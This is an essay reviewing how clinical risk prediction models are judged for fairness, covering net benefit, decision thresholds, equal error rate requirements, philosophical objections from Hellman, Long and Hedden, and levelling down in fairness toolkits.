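Vickers and Elkin's *Decision curve analysis* (2006) introduced a way to judge a prediction model by its consequences using only the data on which researchers test it, without anyone having to put a number on each of the four outcomes. The threshold, which is the lowest risk at which a doctor or patient would choose treatment, is used to calculate how bad they consider a false positive compared with a missed case. A surgeon who would perform an advanced operation at a 10% risk of cancer, but not at a lower risk, is in effect accepting up to nine unneeded operations to treat one cancer.

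To see where the formula comes from, compare using a model with treating nobody. Each true positive adds a − c to the total utility, and each false positive takes away d − b. Dividing by a − c puts everything in units of one true positive, and the ratio (d − b) / (a − c) can then be replaced by t / (1 − t). For n people, this gives:

net benefit = (true positives / n) − (false positives / n) × t / (1 − t)

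Suppose a model with a 5% threshold produces 60 true positives and 300 false positives per 1,000 people. Its net benefit is 0.060 − 0.300/19, or 0.044. Using the model is as good as finding 44 cases per 1,000 people with no false alarms. The 300 false alarms offset the benefit of finding about 16 of the 60 cases.

A model is worth using only if its net benefit is higher than that of treating everyone and that of treating no one, which is zero. Among 894 women, the ovarian tumour model ADNEX found 414 cancers and raised 164 false alarms at the 10% threshold, which gives a net benefit of 0.443. If surgeons had performed the advanced operation on all 894 women, the net benefit would have been 0.428. Using ADNEX instead means missing 20 cancers but sparing 296 women an operation they don't need. A 10% threshold counts nine unnecessary operations as being as bad as one missed cancer, so avoiding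 296 of them outweighs missing 20 cancers, because they are as bad as about 33.

*Decision curve analysis: confidence intervals and hypothesis testing for net benefit* explains that the threshold in this calculation determines both which patients count as positive and how much weight each false positive gets. The same paper describes two models for predicting prostate cancer in men with a raised level of PSA, a protein in the blood. One model, Sunnybrook, ranked men by risk better than the other, but its predicted risks were somewhat miscalibrated. A doctor can't tell from these two facts which model would lead to better biopsy decisions, but net benefit combines ranking and calibration in one number.

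Different patients and clinicians can have different thresholds, as *Evaluating clinical utility of multi-category outcome risk prediction models* points out. Researchers therefore usually calculate net benefit across a range of reasonable thresholds and plot the results as a decision curve. If one model has the highest net benefit across the whole range, people can agree to use it even if they disagree about how to weigh false alarms against missed cases.

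### One threshold for two groups

Suppose a hospital uses the 5% threshold for two groups of 1,000 people each. Everyone has a risk of either 2% or 10%, and the model predicts both risks correctly. Group A has 800 people at 2% and 200 at 10%, while group B has 400 at 2% and 600 at 10%. The hospital treats only the people at 10%.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People with the disease | 36 | 68 |
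| True positives | 20 | 60 |
| Missed cases | 16 | 8 |
| False positives | 180 | 540 |
| False negative rate | 44% | 12% |
| False positive rate | 19% | 58% |
| Chance of disease if treated | 10% | 10% |
| Chance of disease if untreated | 2% | 2% |
| Net benefit | 0.011 | 0.032 |

Two people with the same risk get the same treatment, whichever group they belong to, and each gets the option with the higher expected utility. The hospital seems to neglect sick people in group A and overtreat healthy people in group B when it is judged by error rates, but those rates differ only because more of group A's cases occur among people at low risk. To bring group A's false negative rate down to group B's, the hospital would have to treat most of group A's low-risk members, who can expect more harm than good from the drug.

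Statisticians call this the problem of infra-marginality. An error rate is an average over a whole group, including people whose risk is far above or below the threshold. To find out whether a hospital holds two groups to different standards, one has to compare the people close to the threshold. In *Evaluating algorithmic fairness in the presence of clinical guidelines*, Foryciarz, Pfohl and colleagues use a similar example with risks of 5% and 50%, and conclude that error rates can differ even when every patient receives the best available decision.

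The example is a strong argument against reading unequal error rates as proof of unfair treatment, but it doesn't prove that the difference is harmless. Group A still has 16 people with an untreated disease, and a better model might detect some of them. Net benefit also doesn't show which group the model serves better. Group B's net benefit is three times as high because three times as many of its members have a risk that justifies treatment.

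### Tests on statin decisions

Pfohl, Xu and colleagues (2022) tested this view in *Net benefit, calibration, threshold selection, and training objectives for algorithmic fairness*, examining whether training a model to meet a fairness requirement leaves any group of patients better off than ordinary training does. Their models predicted the ten-year risk of a heart attack, a stroke or death from coronary heart disease, using the insurance records of 5.8 million Americans aged 40 to 75 with no history of cardiovascular disease and no earlier statin prescription. An estimated 13.6% of Black patients and 8.3% of Asian patients had one of these events within ten years, so unequal error rates were to be expected.

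US guidelines recommend that doctors consider a statin when this risk is above 7.5% and high-intensity treatment when it is above 20%. Pfohl and colleagues calculated net benefit at both thresholds, but they had to change the formula. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, had pointed out that the original threshold model often doesn't apply when the disease is the outcome that treatment should prevent. A statin makes a future heart attack less likely, but it doesn't prevent every one.

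The new formula assumes that a statin lowers everyone's risk by the same proportion, 27.5%, and does everyone the same amount of harm. A person with a 20% risk then gains a reduction of 5.5 percentage points, and a person with a 7.5% risk gains about 2 points. A threshold of 7.5% therefore implies that giving 100 people a statin for ten years does as much harm as about two heart attacks or strokes. The formula simplifies to:

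net benefit = share of people treated × 0.275 × (their event rate without treatment − threshold)

If a model leads doctors to treat half of all patients, and 15% of those treated would otherwise have an event, the drug prevents about 21 events per 1,000 patients. At the 7.5% threshold, its harms are equivalent to about 10 events, which leaves a net benefit equivalent to preventing about 10 events per 1,000.

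In their first experiment, Pfohl and colleagues compared ordinary training on all patients with training a separate model for each group, penalising differences in performance between groups, and concentrating on the group for which the model performed worst. They grouped patients by race, ethnicity and sex, and by conditions such as diabetes and kidney disease. No alternative consistently gave every group more net benefit than ordinary training. A few produced small gains for some groups because their predictions were better calibrated, but these gains disappeared when the researchers corrected the thresholds for miscalibration.

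The second experiment tested equalised odds (equal error rates in every group). With ordinary training, Black patients had the highest true positive rate and the highest false positive rate, and Asian patients had the lowest of both. The researchers then applied five strengths of penalty to these differences during training. The strongest penalties made the error rates nearly equal but clearly reduced net benefit in every racial and ethnic group. Net benefit fell mainly because the penalties pulled predictions towards the average, so the model overestimated low risks and underestimated high ones.

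Adjusting the thresholds to account for the distorted predictions recovered most of the lost net benefit, but it also made the error rates at least as unequal as they had been with ordinary training.

The weakest penalties had little or no effect on net benefit, and at the 20% threshold they may have raised it slightly. The ordinary model had overestimated risk, and a mild penalty happened to improve its calibration. Hospitals therefore can't assume that ordinary training produces accurate risk estimates, even on data from millions of patients.

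Foryciarz and colleagues tested the same idea on better data but far fewer people. They used six long-running US heart studies with 25,619 participants, divided into Black women, Black men, non-Black women and non-Black men. They compared an ordinary model with one recalibrated separately for each group and one trained for equalised odds. For each model, they estimated how many patients with a predicted risk of 7.5% or 20% went on to have an event.

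| Model | Observed risk at a predicted 7.5% | Observed risk at a predicted 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 6.3% | 19.4% |
| Recalibrated for each group | 7.6% | 20.0% |
| Equalised odds | 4.2% | 43.6% |

A doctor who followed the guidelines with the equalised odds model would offer statins to people whose real risk was only about 4%, but would not consider high-intensity treatment until the real risk was about 44%. The model ranked patients by risk almost as well as the ordinary one, so a standard check of its accuracy would not have revealed the problem. Stanford HAI's *Ensuring the Fairness of Algorithms that Predict Patient Disease Risk* (2022) adds that the equalised odds model would have led to more overprescribing and more underprescribing than the recalibrated one.

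Recalibration brought the 7.5% threshold closer to its intended meaning in each group, but it also moved the groups' false negative rates further apart. At the 20% threshold, it made calibration worse for some groups. For Black men with a predicted risk of 20%, the observed risk was about 17% before recalibration and about 27% after. Foryciarz and colleagues suspect that they had too few high-risk patients for a reliable correction, and the estimate for Black men is very uncertain.

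These two studies support the view less firmly than their results suggest. They come from the same Stanford research group and share several authors. Neither followed patients whose doctors had used the models, so the benefits are calculations based on the assumed effects of statins. In the insurance data, about 82% of patients left the insurer, started a statin or died before ten years had passed without a recorded event, so the researchers gave extra weight to similar patients with complete records. In both studies, the researchers also judged the models by the view's own standards, net benefit and calibration at a shared threshold. Equalising error rates made the models worse by those standards, but someone who thinks equal error rates matter in themselves could accept that.

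Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, show that a model can support the best decisions at a given threshold without being well calibrated everywhere, as long as it puts patients on the correct side of that threshold. For example, predicting a 60% risk for a patient whose risk is 40% doesn't change a decision made at a 5% threshold. But if a hospital doesn't know in advance how common the disease will be among its patients, or might later change its threshold, the model needs to be accurate across the whole range of thresholds the hospital might use.

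*Risk prediction models for macrovascular complications in type 2 diabetes mellitus*, a 2026 review of models that predict heart disease and other damage to large blood vessels, calls on researchers to report calibration, net benefit and fairness as well as how well a model ranks patients.

### What the rule assumes

A single threshold gives every patient the better option only under certain conditions:

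- The predicted risks are accurate in each group.
- The recorded outcomes are equally reliable in each group.
- People with the same risk have the same amount to gain and lose from treatment.
- There is enough capacity to treat everyone above the threshold.

If the first condition fails, a hospital can apply different rules to two groups without knowing it. Foryciarz and colleagues give the example of a predicted risk of 7.5% that corresponds to a real risk of 10% in one group and 6% in another. If doctors use that predicted risk as the threshold for everyone, people in the first group need a considerably higher real risk, on average, before a doctor offers them a statin.

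A model can be perfectly calibrated and still serve a group badly. If the model in the example above had no useful information about the people in group A, it would give all 1,000 of them the group's average risk of 3.6%. This prediction would be perfectly calibrated, since 36 of them have the disease. But 3.6% is below the 5% threshold that the hospital applies to everyone, so the hospital would treat nobody in group A and miss all 36 cases. The group's net benefit would fall from 0.011 to zero. Pfohl and colleagues acknowledge this problem. A calibration check doesn't show how much more a group could have gained from a better model, so it can be misleading as a test of fairness.

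Accurate predictions for every group may also require group membership as an input. The ordinary models in both statin studies included race and sex. Without race, a model can drift towards the risks of the majority and become less accurate for minorities, according to Ladin, Cuddeback and colleagues (2024), in *Guidance for unbiased predictive information for healthcare decision-making and equity (GUIDE)*. But with race included, two patients whose other recorded details are the same can have different predicted risks, so one may get a statin while the other doesn't. Critics object that this is discrimination, even if both patients face the same threshold. Using race could also encourage doctors to see it as a biological cause of disease. The 14 experts behind the guidance generally objected to using race, but for decisions that patients and doctors make together, they thought it could be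 justified if it clearly improved the predictions and no other available information could do the same.

The second condition fails if, for example, doctors miss a disease more often in one group, because a model can then match the records while underestimating that group's real risk. The third fails if people in one group have more to lose from a false alarm, because the formula then gives that group a different threshold. Pfohl and colleagues assume that gains and losses are the same across groups, but they think their analysis could be extended to the preferences of particular groups or patients.

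A shortage of places creates a different problem. In the original two-group example, 800 people have a risk of 10%, 200 of them in group A and 600 in group B. Suppose they all qualify for treatment, but the clinic has room for only 400 and chooses at random. On average, 10 people with the disease in group A and 30 in group B would go untreated because of the shortage, even though both groups face the same rule. The threshold formula can't be used to judge whether this is fair, because it compares gains and harms for one patient at a time.

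### When patients prefer a high or a low score

Paulus and Kent think the view fits some medical decisions much better than others. They distinguish decisions by what the patient would want the prediction to be.

| Kind of decision | What the patient wants | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Non-polar | The most accurate prediction | Whether to take a statin |
| Positively polar | A high score | Who gets a donor organ or an intensive care bed |
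| Negatively polar | A low score | Whom to quarantine or commit to psychiatric care against their will |

In a non-polar decision, the same patient bears the harm of either a false alarm or a missed case. Paulus and Kent argue that questions of fairness arise when people have competing claims, and there are none here. A model can still be biased, meaning less accurate for one group, and they want developers to correct that.

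In rationing, a false positive can also harm somebody else. If an intensive care bed goes to a patient who would have recovered without it, another patient may die for lack of it. The utilities in the formula leave out this loss because they describe only the patient being assessed. A hospital could instead add up the expected benefit to all patients and give the beds to those who would gain most. That might save the most lives, but Ladin and colleagues point out that it wouldn't necessarily share the beds fairly between groups. They don't think there is an agreed measure of fairness for such cases. They recommend an open process in which the people affected have a say, decisions can be revised, and patients can appeal.

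The view applies even less well to coercion. A health authority quarantines people mainly to protect others, so expected benefit to the person quarantined can't justify it. A false positive takes away someone's freedom without protecting anyone, and that person would always have preferred a lower score. The authority has to weigh one person's freedom against other people's safety, which is a different question from whether a drug will do a patient more good than harm.

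Ladin and colleagues based their guidance on this distinction, and at least three-quarters of the panel agreed with each of its 31 items. Paulus and Kent were both among the authors, so the guidance is not independent support for the distinction. A score can also change category without any change to the model. A statin score is non-polar while a patient and a doctor use it to decide whether the drug is worthwhile. It becomes polar if an insurer pays for the drug only above a risk of 7.5%, because patients who have already decided that they want the drug will hope for a high score.

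## The view that the most harmful error should be equally common in every group

In the two-group example, a sick person in group A has a 44% chance of going untreated, compared with 12% for a sick person in group B. Supporters of expected benefit accept this gap. Others object that the two patients have the same disease and need the same treatment, and that neither chose to belong to a group whose disease is hard for the model to detect. They think the chance that a model detects someone's illness should not depend on that person's group.

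Holders of this view want the more harmful error to be equally common in every group and let the other error vary. They require equal false negative rates across groups if a missed case is worse, which is known as equal opportunity, or equal false positive rates if a false alarm is worse. A hospital can usually meet either requirement by giving each group its own threshold. Equalised odds, which requires both rates to match across groups, is much harder to achieve.

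### Deciding which error is worse

Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, consider which error to compare across groups for several hospital scores. A readmission score helps staff decide who needs extra support after leaving hospital. A false positive uses up a nurse's visit, while a missed case sends a patient home without help and can end in a preventable death, so they compare false negative rates. They do the same for sepsis alerts, but hold the alarm rate fixed so that a hospital can't improve the result just by flagging more people. Scores that predict death in intensive care are less clear-cut, because a false positive could lead doctors to discuss limiting treatment with the family of a patient who would have survived. Roy and colleagues tested KAISEN, which is software for auditing models, only on synthetic patients, so they argue for these harms without having measured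 them.

With opioid risk scores, a false positive can be the worse error. Many US states give doctors and pharmacists access to software such as NarxCare, which uses a patient's prescription history to estimate the risk of misuse or overdose. Prescriptions from several doctors can raise the score, but a person with cancer or a series of operations may need several doctors. If a doctor reacts to a high score by refusing or stopping opioids, a patient who would never have misused them is left in pain and may go through withdrawal. On the equal-error view, such patients should therefore be equally likely to get a high score in every group.

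A missed case can also be fatal here, so the choice of which error rate to equalize depends on what doctors do with the score. If a high score leads to a conversation and a supply of naloxone, a drug that reverses overdoses, a false positive does little harm and the false negative rate matters more. In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, the law professor Hellman (2020) agrees with a similar argument that unequal false positive rates in criminal justice would be less troubling if a high-risk label brought people support instead of prison.

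The demand for equal false positive rates became widely known through criminal justice. COMPAS is a US score that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that 44.9% of Black defendants who were not rearrested had received a higher-risk label, compared with 23.5% of white defendants. Among those who were rearrested, 28.0% of Black defendants and 47.7% of white defendants had received a lower-risk label. The company behind COMPAS replied that a given score meant about the same chance of rearrest for both groups. As with a refused painkiller, a false positive could seriously harm the person without benefiting them.

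### Missed findings on chest X-rays

The best-known medical evidence of unequal false negative rates comes from chest X-rays. In *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* (2021), Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues trained models on about 700,000 X-rays from three public collections from US hospitals. They counted a patient as underdiagnosed if the model reported no finding on an X-ray whose label recorded one, and compared underdiagnosis rates by sex, age, race and type of insurance.

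In the largest collection, from a Boston hospital, the models missed disease more often in female patients, patients under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and patients on Medicaid. Misses were even more common among people in more than one of these groups, such as Hispanic women. Roy and colleagues cite the study as a warning that good overall performance can hide such gaps.

More capable models have not removed the problem. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, tested models that learn from X-rays paired with written reports. Across five collections from several countries, these models underdiagnosed marginalised groups more than radiologists did, and the rates were even higher for groups such as Black women. Newer imaging software can also err in the opposite direction. The commercial mammography system,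 for example, gave Black women more false positives than white women.

A model can have a higher false negative rate in one group even if it reads that group's X-rays as well as any other's. If lung disease is less common in young patients, a single threshold will tend to miss a larger share of those who have it, just as it does in group A. To distinguish lower prevalence from worse reading, researchers have to check the model's calibration in each group. If calibration is good in every group, the remaining dispute is about whether the gap is still unfair.

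### Hellman's argument from belief and action

Hellman argues that a difference in error rates between groups can be unfair, or at least a sign of unfairness, because predictive values and error rates are useful for different questions. A predictive value helps a doctor decide what to believe about a patient, but to decide what to do, the doctor must also consider how bad each error would be.

She gives the example of a mother who finds a live bat in her house. The paediatrician thinks the baby is very unlikely to have rabies, because a bite would probably have woken her and few bats carry the disease, but still recommends rabies shots because untreated rabies is fatal. Similarly, a juror who is 75% sure that a man punched someone should find him liable in a civil case but acquit him in a criminal one. The juror's belief is the same in both cases, but convicting an innocent person is much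 worse than wrongly making someone pay damages.

Hellman then describes a test for a disease that affects two imaginary groups, the Greens and the Blues. The first four rows below give her numbers for 100 people in each group.

| | Greens | Blues |
|---|---|---|
| True positives | 60 | 16 |
| False positives | 20 | 5 |
| False negatives | 6 | 22 |
| True negatives | 14 | 57 |
| Chance of disease after a positive result | 75% | 76% |
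| Chance of no disease after a negative result | 70% | 72% |
| False positive rate | 59% | 8% |
| False negative rate | 9% | 58% |
| False positive rate divided by false negative rate | 6.5 | 0.14 |

The test misses more than half of the sick Blues and flags more than half of the healthy Greens, even though a doctor can trust a result equally in either group. It looks as though someone decided that missing a case matters much more for a Green than for a Blue.

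Hellman holds that fairness between groups means balancing the two errors in the same way for each. If jurors needed proof beyond reasonable doubt to convict white defendants but only proof on the balance of probabilities to convict Black ones, the two groups would clearly be treated unequally. She argues that a rule about how sure to be before acting can also be stated as how many errors of one kind to accept for each error of the other. A different ratio of error rates therefore suggests that the two groups face different rules.

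Hellman says "suggests" because the ratio also depends on who is in each group. If the police arrested people at random on the street, a fair court would free far more people for each one it convicted than if the police had arrested only strong suspects. The Greens have more disease than the Blues, so their ratio could differ even if doctors weighed the two errors identically for everyone. Hellman accepts this and treats the gap as a reason to investigate whether the data are wrong in a way that harms one group, and whether the prediction compounds an earlier injustice. A parole board would compound an injustice if it kept someone in prison because he was abused as a child and people with that history reoffend more often.

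The concern about compounding injustice applies to some medical scores much more than to others. If poverty has raised a person's risk of heart disease, offering a statin on the basis of a score that counts poverty helps to repair the damage. Opioid scores are closer to the parole case. The original Opioid Risk Tool, a questionnaire published by Webster and Webster in 2005, added three points to a woman's score if she had been sexually abused before adolescence, but none to a man's. A doctor who withheld pain relief because of those points would be penalizing her for a crime committed against her. A later revision dropped the question.

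Supporters of opioid scores could answer that withholding pills from one patient keeps those pills from reaching others in the community. Hellman rejects a similar defence of COMPAS, that Black communities gain from lower crime. In her view, a benefit to people who were never scored can't make up for unfairness between those who were.

### What each measure assumes about costs

Hellman's distinction also raises a problem for equal opportunity, because comparing error rates can itself involve an assumption about how much a decision helps or harms people. Wilms and Heitz (2026), in *Fairness vs Performance*, give the example of a treatment that helps people with a disease but has severe side effects for everyone else. They point out that the standard measures treat a positive decision as equally good or bad for people with and without the disease.

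The familiar fairness requirements can be derived by giving each of the four possible outcomes a value for the patient and comparing the average value across groups. If every flag is worth 1 and every non-flag is worth 0, the average for a group is the share of people flagged. The average over only the sick people is the sensitivity, and the average over only the healthy people is the false positive rate. Few people who use these requirements would defend the values if they saw them written down.

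| What must be equal across groups | Whose outcomes count | What this assumes about costs |
|---|---|---|
| Share of people flagged | Everyone's | A flag is worth the same to a healthy person as to a sick one |
| False negative rate (equal opportunity) | Sick people's | False positives have no weight |
| False positive rate | Healthy people's | Missed cases have no weight |
| Both error rates (equalised odds) | Both, but separately | Fewer errors of one kind can't make up for more of the other |
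| Overall accuracy | Everyone's | A false positive is as bad as a missed case |
| Ratio of the two error rates | Both | Only the balance matters, not how many errors there are |

A hospital could satisfy equal opportunity by treating all 2,000 people in the two-group example. It would miss nobody in either group, and its 1,896 false alarms would not count against it. Hellman's ratio has a different weakness, which is that it does not measure how common the errors are. A group with error rates of 10% and 5% has the same ratio as one with rates of 60% and 30%, although people in the second group are six times as likely to suffer either error.

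Wilms and Heitz would instead compare the average value of decisions across groups, basing the values on what happens to patients. This makes the assumptions visible, but someone still has to choose the values and decide whether equality is the right goal. It could also lead a clinic to treat patients who are less likely to be ill while turning away others who are more likely to be. Wilms and Heitz prove that the most efficient way to satisfy some fairness measures is to select people with lower predicted probabilities ahead of people with higher ones.

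### The cost of equal false negative rates

The two-group example shows how much harm equalizing false negative rates can do. To bring group A's rate down to group B's 12%, the hospital would have to find about 12 of the 16 cases it now leaves untreated. All 16 are among the 800 people with a 2% risk, so it would have to treat about 588 of those people.

About 576 of those 588 people don't have the disease. The hospital would cause about 49 false alarms for each extra case it catches, but its 5% threshold means it accepts at most 19. At that ratio, 576 false alarms are as bad as 30 missed cases, and the hospital would be accepting them to prevent 12.

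| Group A | One threshold | False negative rate matched to group B |
|---|---|---|
| People treated | 200 | 788 |
| Missed cases | 16 | about 4 |
| False positives | 180 | about 756 |
| False negative rate | 44% | 12% |
| False positive rate | 19% | 78% |

All of this extra harm falls on group A, the group the policy is supposed to help. Its healthy members would also become more likely to get a false alarm than healthy people in group B, whose false positive rate is 58%. Since the 800 people all have the same predicted risk, the hospital would have to choose 588 of them at random, while treating nobody in group B who has the same risk.

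The hospital could instead close the gap by withdrawing treatment from about 222 people in group B with a 10% risk. This would prevent 200 false alarms but add 22 missed cases, and it would not help anyone in group A. It is an example of levelling down. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) also identifies cases in which a fairness requirement leaves some subgroups much worse off.

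If a missed case is as bad as 49 false alarms, as a defender might argue, the threshold should be 2% instead of 5% for both groups. The hospital would then treat everyone, and the gap would disappear without a special rule for group A. To justify treating the 588 people in group A alone, a defender has to say either that a missed case matters more in group A than in group B, or that equality is worth having even when it does more harm than good by the patients' own standards. The first claim could be true, for instance if people in group A become sicker before anyone notices a missed case. That would justify a lower threshold for group A, but there is no reason to expect that threshold to make the error rates equal.

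### Long's and Hedden's objections

Two philosophers argue that fairness does not require equal error rates. Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, mainly discusses false positives, but he thinks the same reasoning applies to false negatives. He imagines a teacher who grades papers from two sections of a course. Every paper deserves either an A or a B, and whenever the teacher gives a B, there is a 20% chance that the paper deserved an A.

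| | Section 1 | Section 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that deserve an A | 20 | 10 |
| Papers that deserve a B | 10 | 20 |
| Bs given | 10 | 20 |
| Bs given to papers that deserve an A | 2 | 4 |
| Share of A papers that get a B | 10% | 40% |

Filbert, a student in section 2, deserved an A and got a B. He complains that students like him were four times as likely to get the wrong grade as those in section 1. Long replies that Filbert can complain about his grade but not about his section. The teacher would have graded his paper the same way in section 1, and a B there would have been just as likely to be wrong. Filbert therefore has no reason to wish he had been in section 1, and Long argues that a difference between groups is not unfair if it gives nobody a reason to prefer the other group.

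Long also points out that equal error rates can hurt the people they are meant to protect. Suppose a government gives money to defendants with a high risk of rearrest. A "false positive" is now someone who gets the money without being at risk, and the false positive rate would again be higher among Black defendants. To equalise the rates, the government would have to set a higher risk threshold for Black defendants, and so refuse some of them money that it gave to white defendants with the same risk.

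He argues that equal error rates nevertheless sound fair because equal false positive rates resemble a fair lottery. If a decision-maker knew which people were healthy but had to give some of them an unneeded treatment, the fair way to choose would be a lottery in which they all had the same chance. But a doctor doesn't know who is healthy and has to weigh a possible false positive against a possible missed case for each patient.

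Defenders can dispute the claim that Filbert has no reason to prefer section 1. Long looks at the risk after the grade is known, when a B is equally likely to be wrong in either section. A sick patient can reasonably ask instead how likely the model was to find their disease. If sick people in one group are less likely to have the symptoms the model relies on, they have good reason to wish their disease showed up as clearly as it does in others. This is a strong argument for collecting better data or developing a better test, but a weaker one for changing the threshold, which would mean treating more people without making the disease any easier to recognise.

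In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, Hedden avoids the complication of unequal prevalence. He imagines giving people coins with different chances of landing heads and then sending the people at random to two rooms. Each coin is labeled with its true chance of heads. The predictor reads the label and predicts heads if the chance is above 50%.

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | 12 with a 75% chance of heads, 8 with 12.5% | 10 with a 60% chance of heads, 10 with 40% |
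| Heads | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| Chance of heads when the prediction is heads | 75% | 60% |
| False positive rate divided by false negative rate | 3 | 1 |

No predictor could do better, and this one doesn't use the room as an input. Yet its error rates, predictive values and values of Hellman's ratio differ between the two rooms, even though half the coins in each land heads. The errors are more common in room B only because its coins are harder to predict. Of the 11 statistical requirements that Hedden examines, the predictor is certain to satisfy only calibration. He concludes that none of the other ten is necessary for fairness.

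The example refutes the claim that unequal error rates are always unfair, but defenders of equal error rates still have several replies. The labels give the true chances, so people in room B can't ask for a better predictor, as patients often can when developers choose which data to collect and whose disease to study. Hedden also assigns people to rooms at random, whereas race and sex affect people's health and the care they receive, as he acknowledges. His argument is mainly about predictions, and he allows that a fair prediction can lead to an unfair decision. He also accepts that unequal error rates may be evidence of unfairness, which is close to what Hellman claims.

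Long, too, thinks that error rates can matter indirectly. A high false positive rate in one community may do more harm than the same number of errors spread across many. If so, each false positive in that community is worse, and the threshold there should be higher. For example, if many patients in one neighbourhood lost their pain medication because of false flags, their neighbours might stop telling doctors about their own pain. But this argument is based on total harm, and following it would not necessarily make the rates equal.

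### Prevalence at the threshold

If unequal error rates are only a warning, a hospital needs another way to check whether it applies the same rule to each group. In *Fairness On The Ground*, Bakalar, Barreto and colleagues (2021) use a medical example to explain a method they developed at Facebook. A doctor deciding who should have chemotherapy considers an untreated cancer four times as bad as unnecessary treatment. The threshold for treatment is therefore a cancer probability of 1 / (1 + 4), or 20%.

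| Risk of cancer | Women (number with cancer) | Men (number with cancer) | Chemotherapy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 (1) | 10 (1) | No |
| About 17% | 6 (1) | 12 (2) | No |
| 25% | 8 (2) | 4 (1) | Yes |
| 50% | 10 (5) | 6 (3) | Yes |

The doctor applies the same rule to everyone, but misses 2 of the 9 women with cancer (22%) and 3 of the 7 men with cancer (43%). The false positive rates are 44% for women and 24% for men. Hellman's ratio is about 2 for women and 0.6 for men, which could wrongly suggest that the doctor worries more about missing cancer in women.

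That rule is visible in the patients whom the doctor only just decides to treat. If a share r of them have the disease, the doctor accepts (1 − r) / r false positives for each case found. Bakalar and colleagues call r the prevalence at the threshold. Among both women and men, the lowest-risk patients who get chemotherapy have a 25% risk, so the doctor accepts three false positives per cancer in each group.

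Suppose the doctor starts treating men with a 17% risk as well. The false negative rate for men falls from 43% to 14%, much closer to the women's 22%, and someone who looked only at false negative rates would think the decisions had become fairer. But the doctor now accepts five false positives per cancer for men and three for women, and doesn't treat a woman who has the same 17% risk as a man who is treated. Unless there is a good reason for this, such as a more aggressive form of the cancer in men, the doctor has narrowed the gap by introducing a double standard.

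Error rates are a poor guide to the exchange rate because they also count people far from the threshold, a problem called infra-marginality. If the hospital in the two-group example added to group B 1,000 people who had almost no risk, the group's false positive rate would fall from 58% to about 28%, even though nobody's treatment had changed. Similarly, adding obvious cases to group A would lower its false negative rate. Neither change would affect the prevalence at the threshold.

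A hospital can estimate this prevalence from patients whose scores are close to the threshold. Bakalar and colleagues fit a line to these patients' outcomes, giving more weight to patients nearer the threshold, and use the line's value at the threshold. A simple average can be misleading because scores just below the threshold are often more common than scores just above it. If the estimate differs between groups, the hospital is using different exchange rates for them, intentionally or not.

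The method needs accurate records and enough patients near the threshold. It would not work in the two-group example, where nobody has a risk near 5%. It also can't show that a model has too little information about one group, so a gap in false negative rates is still a reason to look for a better model.

### Advice on 63 fairness measures

Researchers can compare groups using many other measures. *Critical appraisal of fairness metrics for artificial intelligence-based clinical prediction models* (Matos, Van Calster and colleagues, 2026), a review in *The Lancet Digital Health*, screened 820 records and found 63 measures in 42 publications. Only 19 of them were developed specifically for health care, and only one to assess clinical utility, meaning whether decisions based on the model are likely to help patients.

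| What the measure compares between groups | Number of measures | Advice |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted risks or the share flagged, without using actual outcomes | 15 | Mostly use with caution or avoid; comparing the share flagged among otherwise similar patients can be appropriate |
| How well the model ranks patients by risk | 12 | Compare the standard ranking measure, the AUROC, together with calibration; avoid most others |
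| Calibration | 5 | Use with caution, with a calibration plot for each group and a measure of ranking |
| Overall closeness of predictions to outcomes | 5 | Use with caution; not essential |
| Particular error rates or predictive values | 18 | Use some with caution, reporting related rates together; avoid equalised odds |
| Summaries of all errors, such as accuracy | 7 | Avoid |
| Clinical utility | 1 | Recommended if there is a clear clinical reason for the threshold |

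The review by Matos and colleagues gives this view only limited support. They think the false negative rate can be informative, but only alongside the false positive rate and at a threshold that makes clinical sense. They advise against the widely used equalised odds measure because it combines the two rates, which makes the result hard to interpret. They would rather ensure that a model works acceptably well for every group than pursue equal numbers regardless of the consequences.

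The one measure of clinical utility is subgroup net benefit, a version of net benefit that accounts for how common the disease is in each group. Matos and colleagues recommend it even though it needs more testing on real data. Their advice reflects expert judgement, not a comparison of patient outcomes under each measure, and two of them, Van Calster and Collins, had already argued for judging models by net benefit. Matos and colleagues also found that researchers rarely report confidence intervals for fairness measures. Without these intervals, a hospital can't tell whether a gap in a small group is real or due to chance.

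## The view that the worst-off group should come first

A hospital can make error rates equal by serving one group worse, for example by withdrawing treatment from people in group B without helping anyone in group A. Some critics conclude that equality is the wrong goal. They still want disadvantaged patients to get better care, but they judge a model by how well the worst-off group fares rather than by the gap between groups.

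Supporters of putting the worst-off group first disagree about how to measure which group is worst off. Some want a minimum level of performance for every group, while others compare how much illness each group has and how much it benefits. The two approaches can lead to opposite decisions about false alarms.

### Equality through worse care

Levelling down means removing an inequality by making the better-off group worse off without helping the other. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) argue in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* that many methods for making models fair do this, usually unintentionally. They imagine a model that predicts lung cancer and misses more future cases among Black patients than among white patients.

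Suppose the model flags 80 of every 100 white patients who will develop lung cancer, but only 60 of every 100 Black patients who will. The developers first move some Black patients from low risk to high risk, choosing from those whose low-risk rating was least certain. This catches ten more cancers per 100 but adds false alarms, and the developers decide that moving more patients would add too many. The model now catches 80% of cancers in white patients and 70% in Black patients. The developers could make these rates equal by moving some white patients from high risk to low risk until the model catches only 70% of their cancers too. For every 100 white patients who will develop cancer, ten more would go undiagnosed, and no Black patient would be better off.

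Fairness software tends to take this second step because it typically looks for the most accurate model that meets the equality requirement, and the step reduces accuracy only slightly. Changing the least certain predictions reduces accuracy the least, so the software changes those in both groups, in opposite directions. Mittelstadt and colleagues found this pattern when they ran two widely used toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360, on standard income and credit data. Developers often report only the remaining gap, so readers can't tell whether one group gained or the other lost.

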